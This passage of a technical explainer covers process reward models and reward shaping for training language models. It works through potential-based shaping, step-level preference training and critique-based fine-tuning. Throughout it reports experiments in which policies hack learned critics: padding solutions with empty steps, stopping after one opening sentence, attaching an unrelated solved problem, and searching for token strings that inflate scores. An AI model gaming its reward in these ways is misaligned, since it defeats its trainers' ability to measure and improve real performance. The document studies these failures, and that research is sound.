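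The slides present the solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which is called potential-based shaping. It assigns each state a number, its potential, as a rough guide to how promising that state is. The program then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

payment = γ × potential after the move − potential before it

Here γ, the discount, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It is 1 in the examples below.

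For a language model, the state is the problem plus the solution so far, and a critic's score can serve as the potential. Suppose the pen problem has a potential of 0.5 before the policy writes anything. The four steps then earn +0.4, −0.1, −0.7 and +0.6. Ending the solution counts as one more move, to a finished state with a potential of 0, and costs 0.7. The total is

(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.9) + (0.1 − 0.8) + (0.7 − 0.1) + (0 − 0.7) = −0.5

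Every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the starting potential is left. Four filler steps at 0.9 would add 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, but ending the solution would then subtract 0.9, and the solution's total would still be −0.5.

Every solution to the problem therefore gets the same −0.5 on top of its answer reward. A right solution totals 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, whatever the critic thinks of their steps. The best policy under the original reward is still the best one. The same holds from any point in the middle of a solution, because the remaining payments always add up to minus the potential at that point. In the usual notation,

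Q\*_new(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q\* is the total reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting perfectly afterwards, and Φ is the potential. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even if the critic is inaccurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this also holds if the potential changes during training, so researchers could keep retraining the critic. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that only the total shaping reward around a loop is fixed, so individual moves within it can still be rewarded. It also states that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other reward for moves between states preserves the best policy in every possible task. A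 fixed bonus for each good step lacks this guarantee, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two conditions: the shaping rewards must use the same discount as the task, and the potential must be zero at the end. If the finished pen solution kept its potential of 0.7, the shaping rewards would total 0.2, and the policy could increase that total by ending on a line that the critic scores highly.

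The guarantee is also useful only when there is another reward. If the shaping rewards were the only ones, every solution to the pen problem would total −0.5, and training would not favor any of them. Potential-based shaping therefore can't replace an answer checker. It also preserves the checker's mistakes, such as rewarding a right answer that follows from two errors.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Q-learning stores an estimate of the future reward for each action, and Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on it as adding the potential to the initial estimates. Bad initial estimates can make learning extremely slow. A poor critic could likewise leave the best policy unchanged but keep a training run of a few hundred updates from getting close to it.

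The cancellation also limits how much the critic can change the policy. Suppose the policy has written the first two steps, where the potential is 0.8, and can continue with "that is 7" or "that is 8". If the credit for a step includes all the later rewards, the wrong line gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and the right line gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The critic's score for the new line cancels out, so the difference between the two lines comes entirely from the answer check. Used this way, the critic only supplies a baseline. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy, but on a problem that the policy never solves, the critic doesn't move the policy in a useful direction on average.

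For the critic's score to affect training much, the method has to credit each step mainly with its own shaping reward and leave out later ones. "That is 7" then gets 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, which penalizes the mistake directly. Progress, as Setlur and colleagues define it, is a shaping reward of this kind. When shaping rewards cancel, they protect the policy from a bad critic but also limit what it can learn from a good one. Here they no longer cancel, so errors in the potential can push the policy in the wrong direction.

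### Applying it to language models

Several papers from 2026 use potentials to train language models, and some don't claim that the theorem's guarantee fully applies to their methods. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools. It elicits an answer before and after a tool call and rewards the change in correctness. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and these answers only approximate the potential, the paper uses the theorem to argue that its method is sound but claims no full guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises along the correct part of a proof and collapses at the first error. It also uses the theory only as a guide, because the true potential is unknown. *SHAPE* (2026) builds advantages from potentials with a discount that depends on length.

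*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's score as the potential and presents a proof that the best policy stays the same. However, the added rewards sum to the finished response's score, which differs between responses. Since the potential isn't zero at the end, the standard theorem doesn't cover this scheme, and the policy can still earn more reward by raising the reward model's score.

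*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) addresses PRMs most directly. It adapts two methods that preserve the best policy, GRM and ADOPS. GRM subtracts the solution's average step reward from each step. The pen scores average 0.625, so the rewards become 0.275, 0.175, −0.525 and 0.075, which add up to zero. Padding changes the individual rewards but not their total. ADOPS lowers the step rewards of a wrong solution that would otherwise match or overtake the best right one, and raises those of right solutions that fall short of the best.

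They tested these on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line labelled 1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total of step rewards and answer reward.

| Step rewards | Right, with the top total (% of all solutions) | Wrong, with the top total (%) | Right, but below the top total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7.4 | 3.2 | 44.8 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
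| GRM | 52.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain sum, three in ten of the top-ranked solutions were wrong. Delta ranked nearly all the correct solutions at the top, along with many wrong ones. Its rewards add up to the score of the first step. The policy chooses that step, so it can still gain from hacking, but only by a limited amount.

Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so these figures show what a policy would have an incentive to do, not whether it would learn better. GRM also has no effect on an algorithm that uses only the total reward for each solution, because its step rewards always add up to zero.

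### Preference pairs from the first error

A label can also guide training without becoming a reward. If a critic finds the first wrong step, researchers can pair it with a correct step for the same position and train the policy to prefer the correct one. In the pen problem, both steps follow "The change is 20 minus 12", and the policy learns to prefer "That is 8" to "That is 7". The first two steps aren't compared, so a later mistake doesn't count against them.

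The best-known method of this kind is Step-DPO, from 2024. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) writes its loss as

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(correct step) − log P(wrong step)])

where σ is the sigmoid function, P is the policy's probability of writing the step, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Take β = 1. If the policy gives "That is 7" a probability of 0.6 and "That is 8" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, it falls to 0.29.

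The paper applied Step-DPO to seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 10,000 pairs. Average accuracy over four sets of problems rose by 1.4 points, but about half of that came from one model that gained 4.8 points, and two models didn't improve.

A second stage trains the policy to recover. Given text that now includes the wrong step, the policy learns to prefer a continuation that flags and corrects the mistake over one that carries on. With 8,416 such pairs, the average gain over the original models grew to 2.3 points, and to 2.6 when GPT-4o also explained each mistake. The newer Qwen3-8B gained only 0.6 and 1.3 points, perhaps because it already corrected itself often.

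Flagging more mistakes didn't make a model more accurate. On Llama-3.1-8B, two earlier self-correction methods flagged 50–55% of wrong steps but lowered accuracy on MATH from 50.4% to about 48.6%. The new methods flagged 33–36% of wrong steps and raised accuracy to 51.0% and 51.7%.

### Corrections at the faulty step

A label that marks a step as wrong doesn't tell the policy what to write instead. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model its own failed solution and a reference solution, and asked it to find the first error and write a single replacement step. They then had the model continue from different points, 32 times per problem, on 334 problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

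| Where the model continues from | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Going back to just before the first error barely helped, so on these problems even a perfectly accurate label for that error would have helped little unless the policy could find a better step. Most of the benefit came from replacing the step, and most of the replacement's benefit depended on the reference solution. The researchers discarded replacements that gave away the final answer, but a replacement can still contain the key idea.

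Next, Yang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct opening of each failed solution plus the replacement step, keeping only replacements that had led to at least one success. This left 1,076 problems out of about 4,500. In a test on 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once, but only 111 when it was also trained on the rest of the successful solution. They suspect that copying whole solutions narrows what the policy explores later.

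Finally, they ran 400 updates of ordinary GRPO with an answer check. The paper's headline average includes the training problems. Without those, the average over its four test sets is:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| GRPO only | 32.0 |
| Hints from reference solutions during GRPO | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten full solutions, then GRPO | 28.7 |
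| Fine-tuning on replacement steps, then GRPO | 34.9 |

The replacement steps therefore added about 3 points to GRPO. The abstract reports a gain of nearly 14 points on one set of olympiad problems, but GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of them. Training on full reference solutions left the model worse than before. A short correction keeps most of the text in the model's own style, whereas a human solution forces it to imitate reasoning it would rarely produce. Yang, Bai and colleagues did not compare their method with step rewards from a PRM, because they knew of no high-quality PRM for this family of models.

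### Critiques as training text

Researchers have also trained an agent's policy to write the critique itself. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a 31-billion-parameter expert model review every turn of an agent's attempts at customer-service and online-shopping tasks. For each wrong action, the expert wrote an explanation and a better action. The training text keeps the mistake and adds a message that the action was wrong, and the agent learns to respond with the explanation followed by the better action. In use, the fine-tuned agent works normally, without writing critiques.

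They compared this with simpler versions, using four agents on two sets of tasks. The average success rates over the eight combinations are:

| Training text for wrong actions | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed | 51.2 |
| Corrected action, with the mistake kept | 52.5 |
| Critique only | 57.4 |
| Critique and corrected action | 59.5 |

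Training on critiques alone beat training on corrected actions in all eight cases, even though the agent trained on critiques saw the right action for the critiqued turns only when the critique described it. Training on critiques and corrections together beat training on corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 points. The average falls to 5.6 points without the case of one small agent that improved by 27 points on the shopping tasks.

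The expert had information that the agent lacked, including reference actions and the grading criteria. Removing this information lowered the three smaller agents' success on the customer-service tasks by 7.5 points on average. Removing the detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake usually had a smaller effect. The 31-billion-parameter expert also improved when it critiqued its own attempts with the extra information. Its success rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping.

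Zeng and colleagues then trained one of the fine-tuned agents on the customer-service tasks with 300 updates of GRPO. On new tasks, it finished about 5 points ahead of an agent that started GRPO without fine-tuning, and it matched that agent's best result after about 60 updates. A third agent, which had first imitated the expert's successful attempts, earned more reward during GRPO than the agent without fine-tuning but did no better on new tasks.

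## What happens when a critic's labels are the only reward?

If a critic supplies the only reward, nothing else in training corrects its mistakes. In many published runs of this kind, the reward kept rising while the policy stopped improving or got worse. All of Cheng and colleagues' critic-only runs ended this way, even with the minimum rule.

### An early warning

Gao and colleagues saw padded solutions in 2024 even though right answers also earned a reward. One solution, to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, opened with the lines "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These lines scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 although they contain no mathematics.

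To confirm the cause, they added nonsense steps to the end of correct solutions or repeated a step in the middle. Both changes raised the total reward. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't prevent this.

The problem was specific to step rewards. When Gao and colleagues instead added a learned score for the whole solution, accuracy on MATH was 30.57%, compared with 30.58% with the answer check alone. They suspect that such a score adds nothing when a more accurate check is available.

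### Testing PRMs under increasing pressure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in three stages. They edited solutions, searched for text that would raise the scores, then trained a policy on the scores alone. The Skywork PRMs predict the chance of success, so a solution's reward was the score of its last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

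In the first stage, GPT-4o edited problems and solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Some edits changed only the wording, which shouldn't affect the score. Others made the reasoning wrong or separated it from its problem, which should lower the score. The table gives the average change for six of the edits.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
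|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated problem | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the problem | yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording did not affect either critic's output, as it should not. Qwen's critic usually detected changed numbers, but its output hardly changed when the problem was missing. The output of Skywork's critic changed only slightly for most of the harmful edits. The row for unrelated problems is uncertain because its averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, according to which Skywork's critic reliably penalised this edit and Qwen's largely didn't.

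Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluent writing and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion fits Skywork's critic better than Qwen's. Qwen's critic lowered its score by 0.85 when the numbers in the problem changed but the solution stayed the same, which a critic that judged only fluency wouldn't do.

In the second stage, Tiwari and colleagues used the critics' internal calculations to search for strings of tokens that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They then added the same strings to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

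A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork critic's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the first set and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the second. These strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork critic's average on the second set rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39. Qwen's average barely changed with one token and fell slightly with 50 or 100.

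Tiwari and colleagues credit the minimum rule for Qwen's resistance. This is plausible because, under that rule, a high score on one step can't make up for a low score on another. But the larger Skywork critic also resisted fairly well without the rule, so size may matter too. The samples are tiny. A policy in training also receives only the critic's scores, so it can't search this efficiently.

### Training on the critic alone

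In the third stage, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems. With the smaller Skywork critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, about one of the 30 problems.

With Qwen's critic, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered with only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This critic had resisted the token search best but failed fastest in training, so resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of how well a critic will work as a reward.

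An empty answer can't get a low score, as in Cheng and colleagues' runs. Suppose a policy gets each step of the four-step pen solution right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it writes a flawless solution 66% of the time (0.9^4), while an opening sentence with nothing after it is always flawless. The opening sentence has a much larger advantage on AIME problems, where a small policy almost never writes a flawless solution.

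Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork policy's gain came from style by having its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The reward should have stayed the same if it reflected the reasoning.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, which the paper attributes to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy hardly rose during training, so much of this remainder probably came from content that the critic also overrated rather than from better reasoning.

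The 43% is a rough estimate because rewording can introduce mistakes or lower the score for unrelated reasons, and the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from before training. In the first stage, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02, which suggests that the drop is specific to the trained policy. However, that test used the larger Skywork critic.

The choice of problems also limits what the training runs can show. If a policy can hardly solve any of the problems, it produces almost no correct solutions for a critic to reward, so any large rise in reward must come from wrong or empty ones. An answer check would also have taught this policy little, but the reward would have stayed near zero instead of rising misleadingly. The experiment covers one small policy and two families of scoring PRMs, and it doesn't show that reward would rise misleadingly on problems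 the policy often solves.

### Training with a generative critic

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, got much better results from a generative critic, but only after blocking several kinds of reward hacking. To label the training steps without known answers, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each of 64,000 solutions 16 times and took the majority vote on each step. They then trained 14-billion-parameter critics on these labels. One critic wrote an analysis of each step before labelling it, while another gave only the labels. Both finished with a verdict on the whole solution.

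Rahman and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the policy. They first fine-tuned it to tag its steps and final answer, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems. In the main runs, the reward was the critic's final verdict, 1 or 0. The step labels could influence that verdict because the critic wrote them first, but they were not a separate part of the reward.

At first, the policy learned to add a second, unrequested problem to its solution. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a walk was 204, but the policy answered 2.5. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the critic gave the whole response a reward of 1. With both critics that label steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

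Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format check, a program that gave a reward of 0 unless the response had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

Other problems appeared when they included the step labels in the reward. One version used

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Under this formula, one wrong step lowers the reward by 0.1 in a four-step solution but by only 0.01 in a forty-step solution. The policy learned to write more steps. At update 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By update 270, it took 39 steps on the same problem, many of which restated the question or split simple arithmetic into pieces. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, but the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it.

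Another version kept a step's advantage only when the step's label agreed with the verdict, so that correct steps in failed solutions weren't penalised. The solutions also grew longer and longer with this version. The critic missed most of the errors in them, so its labels no longer filtered out much.

A third version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step was then worth 0.25 in a four-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution, and the policy put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a similar result. In that paper's critic-only runs, the policy first produced empty or nonsensical answers. In a variant that prevented such answers, it wrote the full solution as one long step.

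The number of steps therefore rose or fell depending on the formula, although the critic was the same. Both problems occurred in versions that did not penalize the number of steps.

Training worked when the reward consisted of the format check and the final verdict. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, first with the policy always choosing its most likely token and then over 16 sampled attempts per problem.

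| Reward | Most likely tokens (%) | Sampled attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Known answers | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Critic without written analysis | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Critic with written analysis | 47.4 | 45.2 |

As a reward, the critic that wrote an analysis beat the known answers by nearly 4 points on both measures. It was slightly worse than the other critic at finding errors on ProcessBench (65.7 against 67.5), so a small lead on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a better reward. Rahman and colleagues also tried a random reward, which left accuracy unchanged, so the gain didn't come from training on an arbitrary signal.

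For 150 updates, rewarding the policy for matching the majority vote among its own answers worked about as well as rewarding it for matching known answers. Training then collapsed when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Using votes to label a critic's training data was safer, because the policy couldn't influence those votes.

One likely reason the critic worked better as a reward than the correct answers is that it learned from a model several times the policy's size, so it could pass on some of that model's knowledge. Because it reads the reasoning, it can also reject an answer that is correct only by luck. The result is good evidence that a critic can train a policy without known answers, but weaker evidence for step rewards, because the reward was a single verdict. On three of the test sets, keeping only the advantages that agreed with the step labels gave 44.0%,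 compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Step labels may therefore help once something stops the policy from padding its solutions.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

The best-known argument against using PRMs as rewards is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which says that models tend to exploit learned reward models during large-scale training and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek therefore avoided them for reasoning tasks. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by checking final answers, running code against tests, and checking the format of responses. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

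The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives three reasons for rejecting process reward models (PRMs). Steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and takes extra resources to retrain. The researchers add that their failure doesn't prove PRMs can't work. They published no numerical results from their PRM experiments.

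Later work supports the objection about defining steps and suggests that the problem is worse than DeepSeek described. If the policy decides where its steps begin and end, it can change its reward by moving the boundaries, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' runs. One solution is to base the reward on a verdict on the whole response, but then each step no longer gets its own reward.

The objection about judging steps is now weaker, at least for problems with short answers. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The sample is small, but the method needed neither human labels nor known answers. The objection still applies to research proofs and agents, where much stronger critics miss many errors.

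Rahman and colleagues' main runs improved the policy without collapsing, as did a few critic-only runs by others, so "inevitably" is too strong. But these runs seem to have lasted hundreds of updates, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. They show that a critic can be useful for a while, but not whether it would stay useful in training on DeepSeek's scale.

When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, it used a learned model of human preferences as a reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

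*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that a similar limit worked for video-editing agents trained with both a process reward and an outcome reward. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when trained on the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. On a fourth type, the gain over the untrained agent was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone. This remedy needs an outcome reward to continue training once the process reward is removed, so it can't be used when the critic's labels are the only reward.

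The objection about compute mostly stands. Rahman and colleagues didn't retrain their critic during the policy's training, but creating the critic's training labels took about a million checks by a 32-billion-parameter model. The critic then wrote an analysis of every solution that the policy sampled. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this computation by deriving step signals from the policy itself, without a separate process reward model. But it builds on outcome rewards, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed for critic-only training.

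### Wrong labels and poor goals

Some of these failures happened because the critic mislabelled the policy's work. Others would happen even if every label were right, because the reward formula favours something other than solving the problem. A failure is of the second kind if the same behaviour would still earn a high reward with a perfect critic.

| What the policy or attacker did | Would it pay with a perfect critic? | Main cause |
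|---|---|---|
| Wrote elaborate wrong solutions | No | Wrong labels |
| Added strings of connecting words | No | Wrong labels |
| Attached a different, solved problem | No | Wrong verdict |
| Wrote one empty opening sentence | Yes, if the reward is the lowest step score | Poor goal |
| Added true but useless steps | Yes, if the reward is the sum of the scores | Poor goal |
| Split a flawed solution into more steps | Yes, if the reward depends on the share of correct steps | Poor goal |
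| Put the whole solution in one step | Only if the solution is correct | Both |

The result in the last row has two causes. Dividing by the number of steps encouraged the policy to write a single step. Rahman and colleagues' critic then split the text up again and usually marked the first part correct, whereas a perfect critic would have labeled the whole step wrong if it contained any mistake.

Similar behaviour can also have different causes. The sentence that Qwen's critic rewarded contains no mistake, so labelling it correct is reasonable. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a policy that shrank its answers to phrases such as "Solution", but there the judge had wrongly marked these phrases as matching a reference answer.

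A more accurate critic would mislabel fewer steps, but a policy could still gain by saying nothing. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on whether the response solves the problem. A verdict on the whole solution meets this requirement, because a perfect critic would reject an empty response.

Labels that measure value (the chance of reaching a right answer from a given step) instead of correctness could also help. If a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, perfect value labels give an opening sentence 0.3 and a finished solution 1 if right and 0 if wrong. When the reward is the last step's score, a full attempt also earns 0.3 on average, so the policy gains nothing by stopping early. This works only if the labels reflect the policy's own chances. If they came from a stronger model that succeeds 80% of the time, the opening sentence would score 0.8, and the policy would earn more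 by stopping there than the 0.3 it averages by finishing.

A reward formula that encourages long solutions can also make wrong labels more common, even from a critic that labels short solutions well. When Rahman and colleagues' policy wrote longer solutions to earn more reward, the critic missed more of the errors in them.

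## Why do some critics withstand training better than others?

Published critic-only runs differ in their critics, policies and reward formulas, so it is hard to tell why some lasted longer than others. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* makes a cleaner comparison between two critics built from the same language model and the same solutions, using each as the reward in otherwise identical training. One critic learned from human labels, and the other, called uPRM, learned without them. On one 7-billion-parameter policy, training with the human-label critic collapsed within 50 updates, while training with uPRM lasted the full 532.

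### Training a critic without labels

uPRM learns from the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. To score a guess that step *j* is the first error, the researchers mark the earlier steps "+" and step *j* "−", then add up the log-probabilities of the marks:

score = log P(+ after step 1) + … + log P(+ after step j − 1) + log P(− after step j)

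Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after step 1 of the wrong pen solution, 0.9 after step 2, 0.3 after step 3 and 0.6 after step 4. Before taking logs, the guess that step 3 is the first error scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.60. The guess that there is no error scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.15.

Scoring one solution at a time gives fairly poor labels, so the researchers put about 13 labeled solutions in one prompt and average their scores. Each labeled solution acts as an example for the next, so labels that follow a consistent standard should make later ones more predictable. But useless labels can be very predictable too, such as when every solution is called flawless or every error is placed in the first step. The researchers subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the solutions are labeled in either of these ways.

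uPRM itself is a scoring PRM. During training it proposes error positions for a batch of solutions and receives the joint score as its reward, plus a bonus for keeping its guesses spread out. Once trained, it reads each solution separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for the critic that learned from human labels.

The solutions came from PRM800K with the labels removed. The data still reflects some human supervision, because Lightman and colleagues chose most of the solutions using known answers and a critic trained on human labels.

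On ProcessBench, uPRM finds first errors much better than the original language model does when it scores each solution alone:

| Problems | Original model (balanced F1) | uPRM (balanced F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

uPRM's average of 48 is still low, more than 8 points below that of the critic Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. On Omni-MATH, it locates 34% of first errors and accepts only 48% of flawless solutions. By this benchmark, uPRM looks like a poor source of rewards.

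### The same training with two critics

The researchers trained three policies with Cheng and colleagues' code, settings and minimum rule, running each combination of policy and reward three times. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. An asterisk means at least one run collapsed, so the score comes from the last checkpoints before the collapse.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
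|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 52.6 | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| Human-label critic | collapsed too early to test | 45.8* | collapsed too early to test |
| Human-label critic, plus answer check on 10% of problems | collapsed too early to test | 46.5* | 47.2* |
| uPRM | 54.3 | 47.3 | 48.6* |
| uPRM, plus answer check on 10% of problems | 54.1 | 47.2 | 48.2* |

On MATH-500 alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9% when trained with uPRM and 80.1% when trained with the answer check. uPRM therefore trained this policy slightly better than the answer check did, despite having weak benchmark scores and no access to answers. The researchers saw no sign of reward hacking in either Qwen2.5-Math model.

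On the smallest policy, the human-label critic was useful for several hundred updates, and its last good checkpoints beat the answer check by 2.6 points. Adding checked answers did not prevent hacking on this policy, although it had in Cheng and colleagues' main runs. In one run, hacking began earlier with checked answers than without them. The researchers added the two rewards with equal weight and did not try other weights or a larger share of checked problems.

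This critic may also have been unusually fragile, since Cheng and colleagues trained another critic on PRM800K's human labels, and it lasted about 270 updates with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Both critics failed on Qwen2.5-7B. With the human-label critic, the policy began to write empty or nearly empty answers around update 30. With uPRM, the failure came later, at about update 100, when the policy began to write one correct opening step and stop. For a problem about |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and uPRM scored this 0.99.

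The two critics were trained on different labels, and uPRM learned by reinforcement learning while the other learned by supervised training. In an appendix, the researchers test which difference matters by using supervised training to train a third critic on labels that uPRM had produced. When this critic rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, the policy wrote complete solutions as one long step instead of giving empty answers. They conclude that the labels, more than the training method, determine which kind of hacking appears.

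That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete. The experiment lacks a fourth critic trained on human labels by reinforcement learning. The conclusion also explains the kind of hacking better than its timing, and it doesn't identify what is different about uPRM's labels. uPRM and the human-label critic learned from the same solutions, which presumably included no empty answers, so both had to extrapolate when scoring empty answers. The human-label critic happened to score them at about 0.65. The researchers say that the source of uPRM's robustness still needs a full explanation.

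### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

The paper cites *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) to support the view that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a critic is. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. They show that learning speed also depends on reward variance, which measures how much rewards differ among the responses the policy is likely to write.

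Suppose a policy answers each problem correctly half the time. Critic A gives every right solution 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. Critic B gives 0.9 and 0.1, but swaps these scores on one problem in five. A ranks every pair correctly and B ranks 80% of them correctly, but A's reward variance is 0.0001 and B's is 0.16.

In a simplified policy with one right and one wrong response to each problem, the push towards the right one is

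push = p × (1 − p) × (reward for right − reward for wrong)

where *p* is the probability of the right response. For A this is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. For B it is 0.2 on four problems in five and −0.2 on the fifth, an average of 0.12. B initially teaches 24 times as fast on average, though it makes the policy worse on a fifth of the problems.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward is.

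GRPO partly avoids the problem because dividing by the group's standard deviation puts both critics' scores on the same scale. But the division magnifies noise too. If A's scores also varied randomly by 0.05, its advantages would mostly reflect that noise.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy to answer general requests, using a strong reward model as the "true" reward in place of human preferences. They compared six rewards, including one that ranked every pair correctly but had its scores compressed into a narrow range. The policy learned much more slowly from that reward than from less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could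 fall.

The best reward model also differed between policies. One public model had the highest reward variance for every policy tested, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it.

These results concern scores for whole responses, and they explain how fast a policy learns better than they explain why training collapses. High variance can also speed up hacking. If a critic scores an empty answer far above a real attempt, the policy quickly learns to write empty answers. uPRM's advantage may be unrelated to variance.

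### Over-optimization

The best-known measurements of how a learned reward fails come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then trained policies to maximize the smaller models' scores. The 6-billion-parameter model's score for a policy first rose and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

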